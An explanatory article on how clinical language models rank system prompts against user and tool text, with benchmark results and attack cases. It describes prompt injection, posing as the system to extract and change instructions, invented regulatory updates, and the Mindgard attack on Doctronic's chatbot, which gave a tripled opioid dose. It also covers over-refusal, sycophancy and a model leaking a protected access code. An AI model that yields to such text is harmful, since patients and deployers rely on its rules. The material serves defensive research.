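# How instruction hierarchies fail in clinical language models

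## How a hospital's rules reach a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time by computing what is likely to follow the text so far. Hospitals and clinics use these models to draft letters, summarise records and answer patients' questions. Hospital staff usually adapt a model by writing rules in ordinary prose rather than rebuilding it. Software places these rules before every conversation as the *system prompt*, which sets the model's role, scope and limits. The hospital or company that configures a model and offers it to patients or staff is the *deployer*.

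Deployers expect the system prompt to outrank anything that appears later in a patient's messages or in documents. The *instruction hierarchy* is this intended order of priority: the model developer's instructions come first, then the deployer's, then the user's, and last any in documents or the results of other software. A *hierarchy failure* is a response that breaks a higher-priority instruction because a lower-priority one conflicted with it. Such a failure might lead a shop's chatbot to give away a discount, or a clinic's chatbot to change a dose despite a rule against it.

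### Clinical uses in 2026

ChatGPT for Healthcare, a workspace that OpenAI launched for hospitals and clinics in January 2026, has templates for drafting discharge summaries, patient instructions, clinical letters and requests for an insurer's prior authorization, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Staff can also use it to summarise care pathways and to consider possible diagnoses and their likelihood, which is much closer to clinical judgement than drafting is. OpenAI tells customers that hospitals can also build their own applications on its models. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI added healthcare configurations of two models, Astra and Sol, with a dedicated index of medical evidence to search, according to company announcements reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

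Companies also make products for patients, and TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) covers three that launched in one month. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health lets people connect their own health records. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare summarises a medical history and explains test results. Amazon One Medical's assistant uses the patient's record to answer questions and connects people with urgent symptoms to clinical care. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, put misuse of AI chatbots at the top of its list of health technology hazards for the year.

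OpenAI cites a study with the clinic operator Penda Health in which a copilot built on OpenAI's models reduced diagnostic and treatment errors in routine primary care. This is a vendor's summary of a favourable result, and a fall in clinical errors does not show that the copilot followed its deployer's rules.

### What arrives in the model's input

A clinical deployment starts from a model, either general or tuned by its developer for medicine, and nearly everything else that shapes a reply is text. ChatGPT for Healthcare uses tuned models, which 24x7's *OpenAI Launches OpenAI Healthcare* describes as GPT-5 models developed for healthcare workflows and evaluated in physician-led tests.

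Take an invented hospital that offers a medication assistant through its patient portal. Its system prompt contains four rules:

1. The assistant discusses only medicines on the patient's list.
2. It never changes a dose.
3. It sends emergencies to a triage line.
4. It reveals records only to people whom the portal has authenticated.

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, signs in and asks what to do about the tablet she forgot last night. The model first outputs a *tool call*, a request to other software, in this case to the records system for her list of medicines. The hospital's software adds the records system's response to the model's input. It may also perform *retrieval*, which means searching a store of documents for relevant material, and add the hospital's leaflet on missed doses. The model then writes its reply. When she asks her next question, the input includes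 the whole exchange as conversation history, including the model's earlier output.

| Text in the input | Who writes it | In the medication assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The deployer | The four rules |
| User message | A patient or clinician | The question about the forgotten tablet |
| Conversation history | The user and the model | Earlier questions and replies |
| Retrieved documents | Guideline authors, other hospitals, anyone whose letter is on file | The leaflet on missed doses |
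| Tool results | Other software, often passing on what people typed into it | The list of medicines |

The deployer controls the first row completely and the others only in part. A hospital can vet its own leaflets, but not every letter another clinic has sent over the years, and it can't control what a patient types.

### The ranking, and where it comes from

The hospital's rules and all other messages reach the model as a single sequence of text, with markers that show where each message begins and what type it is. The markers identify the system prompt but don't make the model prioritize it, so the model has to learn that priority in training, and it learns it imperfectly.

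The proposal to train models to prioritize system prompts dates to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI. They argued that models often gave system prompts the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties, and that this was behind several attacks that people had been treating as separate problems. They compared the situation to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges. Their solution was to rank messages by type, with system messages first, then user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last.

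Most user requests are legitimate, so a ranking alone would be too blunt. Wallace and colleagues sorted lower-level instructions by how they relate to the higher ones. *Aligned* instructions share the constraints or goals of the higher level, and the model should follow them. The warfarin patient might ask for her answer in Spanish or in shorter sentences, and none of the four rules prevents this. *Misaligned* instructions should have no effect. Some oppose a rule outright, such as a demand for a new dose. Others fall outside the model's assigned task, such as the paper's example of a question about fluid dynamics put to a car-sales bot, or a patient's request for help with a tax form.

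The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it can and refuse only when it has no other way to proceed. If a sentence in a retrieved letter tells the model to recommend a product, the model can answer the patient's question as though the sentence were absent. If the patient asks only for a changed dose, the model has nothing else to answer, so it should refuse and ideally direct the patient to someone who can help. The rule is stricter for tasks such as summarising or translating a document, where the authors treated no instructions in the supplied text as aligned, because the model should summarise or translate the text whatever it contains.

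The opposite error is *over-refusal*, in which a model declines a legitimate request because it resembles a forbidden one. For example, a medication assistant might refuse to explain a missed dose because the question mentions a dose, which makes no one safer. Over-refusal occurred in the original experiments. The trained model followed harmless instructions almost as well as its baseline on most tests, but it did worse on innocent questions about the system prompt and on benign requests that resembled attacks.

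OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 8 May 2024, within weeks of the paper (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). The draft ranked instructions by source, from highest to lowest: platform, developer, user and tool. By default, it treated instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information rather than commands. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised this choice in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In September 2025, OpenAI changed the order to Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

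A "developer" in OpenAI's list is a business that builds an application on the model, so a hospital's system prompt carries developer authority, the third level from the top. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that neither deployers nor users can override the hard rules at the two levels above it, Root and System. Many other policies are defaults that give way on request. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a standing policy against abuse. A hospital's rules should therefore take precedence over the patient's instructions but not over OpenAI's.

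Tool results have no level of their own in the five-part list, and the rules for handling them have changed. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained their model to ignore every instruction that appeared during browsing or tool use. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, provided that this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The looser rule helps hospitals in cases such as a pharmacy system replying that a prescription needs a pharmacist's signature, an instruction the model should follow. However, it also requires the model to judge which of these instructions are genuine, which the 2024 rule did not.

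The latest revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, keeps the broad order of authority. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The company adds that fidelity to these parties doesn't mean literal obedience. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it aims for good judgement where instructions don't explicitly address the situation, and many such situations will arise under any four-rule system prompt. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. None of these sources measures how models behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*,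 OpenAI concedes that current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

### Who can supply conflicting text

A patient may keep asking for something the rules forbid. A model that gives in to what a user wants or believes, despite the evidence or the rules, shows *sycophancy*, which can happen without an attack. The patient may also try a *jailbreak*, an attempt to get output that the model's safety training or rules forbid. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists role-play, hypothetical framing and odd phrasing as the usual techniques; in health care, a user might present a dangerous question as fiction or teaching material.

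*Prompt injection* is text that gets a model to treat an outsider's words as instructions. It is *direct* if the user types it and *indirect* if it arrives in other material. Goh and colleagues illustrate the direct form with a user who tries to cancel the system's earlier instructions and extract a list of patients with a particular diagnosis. Against the medication assistant, this would target the rule about authenticated access. Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap heavily, and authors distinguish them differently. It is useful to separate them by target, since an injection is aimed at the deployer's application, while a jailbreak is often aimed at safety behaviour that the developer trained into the model.

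Clinicians are a more awkward case because they usually mean well and are often right when they disagree with a rule. A doctor who asks the assistant to halve a dose may be right, but in the hierarchy she is a user, on the same level as the patient. Typing that she is a doctor doesn't change her level, because the claim is itself user text. Her professional authority counts only if the deployer has written it into the system prompt or if the login system passes her verified role to the model.

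Third parties who write documents that the model reads may never use the system themselves. Goh and colleagues point out that in a documentation tool connected to the patient record, hostile instructions could sit in imported clinical notes or external documents until a model processes them. The user would then have done nothing wrong and might see nothing unusual. The potential harm depends on what the model can do next. Goh and colleagues also describe a discharge assistant that drafts instructions and prepares medication changes but waits for a clinician's approval before it updates anything. This approval step is one of several safeguards that work outside the model.

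Software between the user and the model can also change the text. A malicious browser extension or a compromised link between two hospital systems could add a sentence to a patient's question after she presses send. The model would receive that sentence labeled as the user's and give it the user's priority. If the attacker altered the system prompt, even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would follow the altered text as if it came from the deployer.

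### Broken rules, unsafe answers and harmful rules

Suppose the warfarin patient asks the assistant whether she may take two tablets tonight, argues for a while, and gets a yes. This is a hierarchy failure because the system prompt forbade dose changes, and it would be one even if two tablets were the right dose. To detect such failures, a tester needs an explicit rule and a lower-priority instruction that conflicts with it.

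*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, presents a test of this kind. It has 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions and 365 without a conflict, which show whether a model can do the task when nothing interferes. Across 32 model configurations, compliance with the higher-priority instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The scenarios come from templates and have a single user turn, so they provide little evidence about how a model responds to a patient who argues for twenty minutes, but each result does concern a stated rule.

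Without the rule about doses, a yes in the same conversation would still be *unsafe output* if two tablets would harm her. Unsafe output is medically harmful advice or action, whether or not an explicit rule forbids it. But the yes would not be evidence about the priority of the hospital's rules, because the hospital gave no instruction about doses. A good deal of medical safety testing has this form. For example, Goh and colleagues describe MedSafetyBench, which tests a model's safety training by scoring how appropriately it handles unsafe medical requests. McCauley and colleagues similarly observe that security tests for models that use tools don't necessarily involve an explicit conflict between instructions of different priority.

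Even the founding paper on instruction hierarchies mixes following higher-ranked instructions with refusing harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues reported that training on the hierarchy raised resistance to jailbreaks by over 30%, but they also observed that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction. Their jailbreak tests put the attack text in the system message, which had the highest rank in their hierarchy. Refusing such an attack is desirable, but it can't show that the model put a deployer above a user.

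Obeying instructions can also do harm. Suppose the patient has a headache and asks whether she can take ibuprofen she bought at a supermarket. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin. It isn't on her list, so the first rule bars the assistant from discussing it. A model that complies withholds a warning she needs, even though the hierarchy has worked as designed. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec lists harm from simply following user or developer instructions among the risks, and makes exceptions to obedience for specific categories of request (OpenAI, 2025).

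These failures need different remedies. Better ranking of instructions would have protected the patient who argued for two tablets. It would not help a hospital that never wrote a rule about doses, and it would make the model stay silent about ibuprofen more reliably. Yet studies often report a single number, the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden or unsafe result. A rate of 30% could mean that a model broke its deployer's rule in three out of ten conversations, or that it gave dangerous advice in three out of ten with no rule in place. The meaning depends on what the testers put in the system prompt.

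## Why models do not reliably rank instructions

### One row of tokens

The hospital's software joins the warfarin patient's question to the system prompt and the other messages using a *chat template*, a fixed pattern that marks each message with its role (system, user, assistant or tool). It then splits all the text, including the markers, into *tokens*, which are fragments about the length of a short word. The model receives these tokens as a single sequence.

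The model uses the whole row to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The rule against dose changes makes refusal more likely, and a request for two tablets makes agreement more likely. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end of the row and runs the model again, until it picks a token that ends the message. No separate component compares the ranks of two instructions and discards the lower one. The role markers are also tokens in the row, and their influence comes from training.

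Most of a model's training uses ordinary text, which contains no system prompts. Developers introduce the system and user roles late in training, using conversations in which the correct reply follows the system message when the user contradicts it. This makes the model more likely to comply, especially in conversations that resemble the training examples, but doesn't guarantee it. The training may help less when a rule is unusual or a request is oddly phrased. Developers also fix the set of roles at this stage, as Zhang, Li and colleagues point out in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026). A hospital therefore can't add a role for pharmacists and expect the model to know where it ranks.

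Ordinary software controls access with a table of permissions. When a nurse requests a file, the records system looks up her account in the table and either returns the file or refuses. The wording of her request has no effect on the result, and an administrator can read the table to see in advance what each account can open. Bugs and careless settings can make permissions fail, but an engineer can usually find and correct the faulty line. A language model contains no such table. The medication assistant's fourth rule, about revealing records only to authenticated people, reads like a permission, but the model processes it as text, and other text can outweigh it. If the portal never sends the model another patient's file, the model can't reveal it, whatever anyone types.

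Zhang and colleagues found that the same ranking of instructions did not reliably produce the same result. They wrote a number beside each instruction and told the models that the higher number takes priority. They then shifted the numbers by up to three while keeping their order the same, which would change nothing in a permission system. In five of the six models, the result flipped between pass and fail on at least 8% of the coding tasks. The sixth model flipped less often, but it failed nearly every task. Random sampling could explain some of these flips.

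### A measure of priority

A model may break a rule because a patient asked it to, or because it follows that rule badly in any conversation. A plain compliance rate mixes the two. The *compliance ratio* separates them. For a system instruction *s* and a conflicting user instruction *u*, it is:

**P(reply satisfies *s*, given *s* and *u*) ÷ P(reply satisfies *s*, given *s* alone)**

P is a probability, which a tester estimates as a share of test conversations. A ratio of 1 means the conflicting request made no difference, and a ratio of 0 means the model never followed the rule when the conflicting request was present.

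Suppose the hospital tests its rule against dose changes on two models, using 200 ordinary questions about missed doses and 200 requests for a new dose (the numbers are invented). Model A follows the rule in 196 of the ordinary conversations (98%) and 147 of the new-dose requests (73.5%). Its ratio is 73.5 ÷ 98 = 0.75, so its compliance falls by a quarter when patients request a new dose. Model B follows the rule in 160 ordinary conversations (80%) and 152 new-dose requests (76%), for a ratio of 0.95. Model B ranks the two instructions better, but it changes doses in 40 conversations where nobody asked it to. The hospital would need to report both rates along with the ratio, because a wrong dose can harm a patient even when the model ranks the instructions well.

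The ordinary questions also need to be ones where the model might mention a dose. Otherwise, almost any model would score close to 100% on them, and the ratio would be about the same as the conflict rate.

A model may also satisfy a rule by habit. One that prefers to answer in English will seem to obey a system prompt requiring English, even when the user asks for French. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues controlled for this by also putting both instructions in the same kind of message, where neither outranks the other, and checking whether moving one to the system prompt made the model follow it more often. Across eight models and 41 pairs of constraints, some models followed it more, some showed little change, and some followed it less. The extreme case was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts.

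### Simple formatting conflicts

The best-known evidence that models rank instructions badly comes from *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in 2025. *Control Illusion* used conflicts simple enough for a program to judge the result. It combined 100 everyday writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible constraints: English or French, capitals or lowercase, over 300 words or under 50, at least ten sentences or fewer than five, including or avoiding certain keywords, and using one word often or rarely. The system prompt held one constraint, and the user message held the task and the opposite constraint. Each constraint was tested in both positions, which gave 1,200 test cases.

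The six models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. With a single constraint and no conflict, they complied 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When the user contradicted the system prompt, they followed the system prompt on average between 9.6% (Qwen) and 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of the time. These averages cover short and long versions of the prompts and three ways of arranging them.

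The paper reports both rates needed to calculate the compliance ratio. The table covers the short prompts in their simplest arrangement, and its last column divides the second rate by the first.

| Model | Constraint alone | Constraint in system prompt, user asks for the opposite | Compliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 0.16 |
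| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 0.52 |

The ratios are approximate because the single constraint was in the user message and the system prompt was empty. Each constraint took the system position equally often, so a model that ignored both role and position would satisfy the system's constraint in half of the cases where it satisfied exactly one. GPT-4o mini did so in 47.5% of those cases, close to the rate expected from a model with no hierarchy. Qwen did so in 14.4%, so it strongly favoured the user's constraint.

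Telling the model in the system prompt that it must always follow the constraint raised GPT-4o's score on the short prompts from 47.0% to 63.8%, but raised Qwen's only from 10.1% to 11.8%. Larger models did not always do better, since GPT-4o did worse on average than its smaller version. Models also had biases that could outweigh the ranking. All six tended to produce lowercase rather than capitals and more sentences rather than fewer, whichever constraint had priority.

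The models seldom mentioned the contradiction. Llama 3.1 70B did so most often, in 20.3% of replies, but in those replies it still followed the user more often than the system prompt. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12.0% of replies and almost never followed the user in those, though about half satisfied neither constraint. Geng and colleagues attribute this difference to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. Because models seldom mention the contradiction, a reply that breaks a hospital's rule will usually look like any other reply.

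In the 2025 version of the paper, Geng and colleagues also numbered the two constraints and stated which had priority. Compliance with the preferred constraint rose to between 37.2% and 80.7%. For most models, this statement worked at least as well in the user message as in the system prompt, which is odd if the system prompt has special authority. The models seem to have responded more to a clear explanation of priority than to the markers that were supposed to convey it.

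#### Expertise and consensus

Models learn from text full of managers, experts and majorities. Geng and colleagues tested whether these social cues influence models more than role markers do. They put both constraints in one user message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of surveyed experts and a minority. The figures show how often three of the models followed the higher-standing source, counting only replies that satisfied exactly one constraint.

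| Model | System prompt over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

The paper concludes that social standing influences models more than the system and user roles do. The researchers varied the order of the constraints and which source each came from, so a model that ignored the cue would score 50%. Consensus scored well above that in every model, but the evidence for the other cues is weaker. Qwen scored only 54.0% for the chief executive, and Claude's 32.4% suggests that it followed the intern more often. Part of the gain over the first column may come from removing the system prompt, since a model can't favour the user message when that message contains both constraints.

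*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) also casts doubt on expertise as a cue. In its pilot study, describing a model's conversation partner as having a doctorate and 18 years of experience made a difference of only 6%, which was not statistically significant. Explicit statements of authority had more effect. A patient who writes that most doctors approve of double doses may therefore have more influence than one who lists her qualifications, although neither study tested medical advice.

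### Where the process breaks

Compliance rates show how often models fail without showing why. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, looked for the cause in reasoning models, which write out intermediate working, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. The two researchers, both at the chip company NVIDIA, divide the process into finding the relevant instructions, working out which take priority, and writing a reply that follows them. The medication assistant could fail at each of these points when the warfarin patient asks for two tablets:

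- **Missing the instruction.** The trace discusses her forgotten dose and never mentions the rule against dose changes.
- **Resolving precedence wrongly.** The trace mentions the rule but concludes that her request overrides it.
- **Reasoning correctly but answering in breach.** The trace concludes that the assistant must not change the dose, and the reply tells her to take two tablets anyway.

Finding the instructions is hard because the same text can be an instruction in one conversation and information in another. Kariyappa and Suh give the example of an email asking when a company will release its next product. If the user wants a summary of her inbox, the model only has to report what the email says. If she wants the model to answer her emails, the email becomes a request to act on, and it conflicts with a system rule against sharing project details. A letter from another clinic asking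 for a patient's results would raise the same problem in a hospital.

Kariyappa and Suh used IHEval, a benchmark that another group published in 2025. It contains aligned and conflicting instructions across system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs, and it scores replies with programs. They used its conflicts between system and user messages, of which 541 concern observable features such as word counts and forbidden words, and 1,860 concern safety, with users trying to extract protected text or gain access. To imitate longer conversations, they inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting request. They tested Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used a language model to classify each failure from its trace.

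Longer conversations generally led to more failures, and the causes differed between models. With no inserted exchanges, Qwen broke the formatting rules mostly because it misjudged which instruction took precedence. As the conversation grew, more of its failures came from missing the system instruction altogether. Gemma's few failures shifted the same way. On the safety examples, Qwen continued to misjudge precedence, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly reasoned correctly but then gave answers that broke the rules. In one case, the system prompt contained a secret access code and a rule against revealing it. The model noted the rule in its reasoning trace, but its reply restated the system instructions in another form, including the code.

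In a separate test with Gemma, the system prompt required English and the user finally asked for French. Compliance with the system prompt fell from 61.7% with one exchange inserted before the request to 0.0% with eight. Yet when the researchers asked the same model only whether the request conflicted with the rule, or whether the reply broke it, it answered correctly almost every time. The model could identify the conflict even in a conversation where it failed to act on it, and Kariyappa and Suh used this ability to build monitors that check requests and replies.

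A trace is useful evidence, but it may leave out part of what produced the answer. Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked instead at the numbers inside the model as it processed the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple classifier used these numbers to predict which instruction the model would follow. Its balanced accuracy was 97%, 17 percentage points higher than that of a classifier given only descriptive data about each test. So the model can contain a readable signal about the conflict and still favour the user. Adjusting those numbers raised compliance with the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, although in *Who is In Charge?* a similar method strengthened whichever instruction the model already preferred.

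These causes need different fixes. Repeating a rule later in the conversation might help a model that missed it, but would do little for one that cited the rule and then broke it. A hospital that sees only the final reply can't tell which cause was responsible.

### How far newer models have improved

The models in *Control Illusion* date from 2024, and the best newer ones do much better. The clearest comparison is in IH-Benchmark, where McCauley and colleagues ran GPT-4o and models from 2025 and 2026 through every scenario five times. Each model's overall score averages its results on two kinds of conflict. In 499 scenarios, a user contradicts the system prompt. In the other 1,824, the user has a legitimate task, and a tool returns content, such as an email or a web page, that contains a conflicting instruction.

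| Model and setting | System prompt over user | User over tool result | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 93.0% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 94.0% | 81.2% | 87.6% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% | 76.9% |
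| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 77.7% | 32.6% | 55.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 32.9% |
| Mean of all 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% | 77.1% |

GPT-4o failed 26.3% of the time overall, while GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning failed 2.2% of the time on the same test, a large improvement within one company's models. When instructions did not conflict, the 32 configurations passed an average of 96.6% of the system-prompt checks and 98.3% of the tool checks, so most of the failures under conflict were due to the conflict.

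Comparing figures from different papers would be misleading. GPT-4o followed the system prompt 85.7% of the time in IH-Benchmark but 40.8% on average in *Control Illusion*. Part of the gap probably comes from scoring. IH-Benchmark can count a refusal as obeying a prohibition, whereas *Control Illusion* required a finished piece of writing in the right format and counted a mixture of the two formats as a failure.

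The improvement also depends on settings the deployer chooses. Turning off reasoning in GPT-5.4, which makes replies faster and cheaper, cut its overall score from 97.8% to 87.6%. Small models did worse, with GPT-5 Nano scoring 58.9% on low reasoning. Hospitals can run open-weight models on their own machines to keep records in-house, but these models averaged 78.6% on system prompts and 55.5% on tool results, compared with 88.7% and 79.3% for closed models. However, Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that McCauley and colleagues ran on a rented server, beat several closed models.

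#### Rules that hold and rules that don't

Models follow some kinds of rules far more reliably than others. When a user challenged the system prompt, models followed restrictions on topics and opinions in 93.8% of cases on average. They followed a ban on calling one named tool in 89.5% of cases, but a ban on calling any tool in only 53.2%. When the system prompt required certain details in a record and a user tried to persuade the model to omit them, models included them in 68.7% of cases.

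When the conflicting instruction came from a tool result, models resisted forbidden actions more often than changes to their replies. They resisted instructions to close other people's support tickets in 94.0% of cases, but resisted instructions to misreport the tool's output in only 45.4% and instructions to change the language of the reply in 45.9%. For the medication assistant, this suggests that blocking a forbidden action might be easier than getting the list of medicines to the patient intact.

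Compliance also depended on wording. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of direct requests. Also dictating the exact refusal lowered the score to 85.0%, partly because a reply then had to include that refusal as well as follow the rule to pass. Compliance was slightly lower for indirect requests (83.1%) than for direct ones (85.8%). A patient may get a warfarin dose from the assistant more easily by asking how much someone of her weight usually takes than by asking it to change her own dose.

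#### More than two levels

A hospital may need to rank more levels of instruction than system and user. Its system prompt could combine a national guideline, hospital policy, a ward protocol and a consultant's preferences in one message with a single role marker. Zhang and colleagues built ManyIH-Bench to test models on longer rankings like this. It has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of priority. About half are coding problems with contradictory style rules, and the rest are drawn from 46 real applications. Each conflicting instruction carries a tag with its priority level, so the model doesn't have to infer the ranking.

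The best of 13 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2%, though both did very well on IH-Benchmark. Models' scores fell by between 6.8 and 24.1 percentage points when the tasks went from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts, even though the number of instructions to follow stayed the same. GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks rose from 15.5% with no extra reasoning to 60.9% at the highest setting.

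These scores understate how often models follow the right instruction, because a task counts as passed only if the model follows every instruction that should take priority. The tasks from real applications average almost 13 such instructions. A model that got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about half of these tasks. The authors' checks of the test material also suggest that a perfect model might score only about 80%. The results still show that good scores with two levels of instructions don't carry over to a prompt with many ranked rules, though they don't mean that GPT-5.4 gets six conflicts in ten wrong. A hospital would do better to settle disagreements between its policies before writing them into the system prompt.

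### What a hospital can take from non-medical tests

These tests measure ranking largely in isolation, which makes them useful for some of a hospital's rules. McCauley and colleagues mostly chose requests that would be harmless in another setting, so that a model's safety training would not decide the result. The assistant's rule about discussing only listed medicines is similar, because naming another drug is usually harmless and the model has little reason to avoid it apart from the system prompt. The benchmark's closest match to this rule is its topic restrictions, which models followed well. The rule about revealing records resembles the benchmark's restrictions on disclosure, which models upheld against users in 82.0% of cases on average. Nothing in the benchmark closely resembles the rules on changing doses or referring emergencies.

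A model might follow a hospital's dose rule more or less reliably than it follows a formatting rule. Developers train models to be careful with medical advice, which might support the hospital's rule even when the model fails to rank its instructions correctly. But a model has more reason to help a frightened patient in pain than to grant a request for lowercase letters. Geng and colleagues note that they did not evaluate safety rules, so their low scores don't show how often a clinical assistant would change a dose. High scores on IH-Benchmark don't show this either. Some of its scenarios are set in healthcare, but its health agent handles support tickets, and its paper says that such labels describe a test's setting, not a model's reliability in that field.

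The results are more useful for choosing between models. A hospital could reasonably rule out a model like Qwen 3 235B, which followed instructions in tool results 95% of the time, for any assistant that reads letters from outside the hospital. It should compare models at the reasoning setting it intends to use and on each of the two kinds of conflict separately, because Grok 4.20 did well on one and poorly on the other. The 32 configurations did not include Astra or Sol, the models for which OpenAI has added healthcare configurations, so their scores on this benchmark are unknown.

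The number of rules a deployed assistant will break also depends on how often conflicts arise. If 500 patients a month asked the assistant to break a rule, and GPT-5.4's 1.7% failure rate against users carried over, the assistant would break a rule eight or nine times a month. Both assumptions are doubtful. IH-Benchmark has only single-turn conversations, and Gemma's failures after eight harmless exchanges suggest that a model can become less likely to follow a rule in a long conversation, even before the patient starts to argue.

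## Patients who claim authority, argue or insist

A patient who wants the medication assistant to break a rule can't edit the system prompt, but what she types can still outweigh it.

### How a message displaces a rule

A patient can claim authority by posing as the system or as the people who run it. In a model's training examples, system messages probably differ from users' messages in style as well as in their markers. They describe settings and roles, and they sound official. A patient who writes in that style, or who claims to be the engineer maintaining the assistant, gives the model some of the same cues without the marker. Geng and colleagues found that a statement of priority worked about as well in the user message as in the system prompt, which fits this explanation.

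People who pose as the system often start by asking the model to reveal its instructions. The model receives the system prompt and the conversation as one sequence of text, so it can easily repeat the prompt, and only training or another rule discourages it from doing so. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the security company Mindgard, said in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that researchers can usually extract a chatbot's system prompt just by talking to it. Disclosure doesn't harm patients by itself, but it shows an attacker which rules exist and how the deployer phrased them, so a hospital should write its system prompt on the assumption that patients will read it.

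An invented policy update works differently, because it can change the facts a rule depends on without changing the rule. Medical guidance keeps changing after a model's training cutoff, so deployers want the model to prefer newer information in the conversation to what it learned in training. Retrieval depends on this preference, and a false update exploits it. If the system prompt requires standard doses and a user supplies a fake bulletin with a new standard, the model can recommend a dangerous dose while appearing to follow the prompt. The model can't check from the conversation alone whether the issuing authority exists.

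Users can also recast a request as fiction or as an exam question. The rule against dose changes concerns advice, so the model has to judge whether a dose in a story counts. Developers train models to write about crime and illness, so complying with this kind of request is usually correct. For the medication assistant, the ranking makes this easy to resolve because writing stories is outside its task. A hospital tool that drafts teaching cases for medical students would find it harder to distinguish a genuine request for a case from a disguised request for advice.

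Repeated pressure can work even when the patient doesn't disguise the request. Each new message gives the model another chance to agree, and adds text between the system prompt and the next reply. Training may also make models more likely to give in. Developers tune them partly on human ratings of their answers, and *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this can reward answers that people like over correct ones.

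Claims of medical expertise seem to have surprisingly little effect. Science-Based Medicine describes an experiment in which researchers gave models fabricated medical claims in ten rhetorical styles. Models accepted 32% of the claims when the wording was neutral. Most of the styles, including appeals to popularity and emotion, made acceptance less likely. Attributing the claim to a senior doctor was one of two exceptions, and it raised acceptance very slightly. The experiment measured acceptance of false claims, though, and a model that doubts a claim may still be persuaded to break a rule.

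### The Doctronic test

Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs a telehealth clinic in all 50 US states and offers the public a medical chatbot. On 6 January 2026, Utah signed an agreement with the company that allows its AI to renew prescriptions. That month Mindgard, a London AI security testing company, attacked the public chatbot. Axios published the results in March in *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*.

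The researchers began by posing as the system rather than a user, according to SC Media's *Healthcare AI vulnerable to prompt injection, security experts warn*. The chatbot recited its instructions and then accepted changes to them. It also disclosed some of its safeguards and gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff. Knowing the cutoff, the researchers invented later regulatory news and attributed it to an authority that doesn't exist.

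The chatbot accepted the news and stated that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines. It also reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and gave the standard dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, which Axios describes as triple the typical level for most adults.

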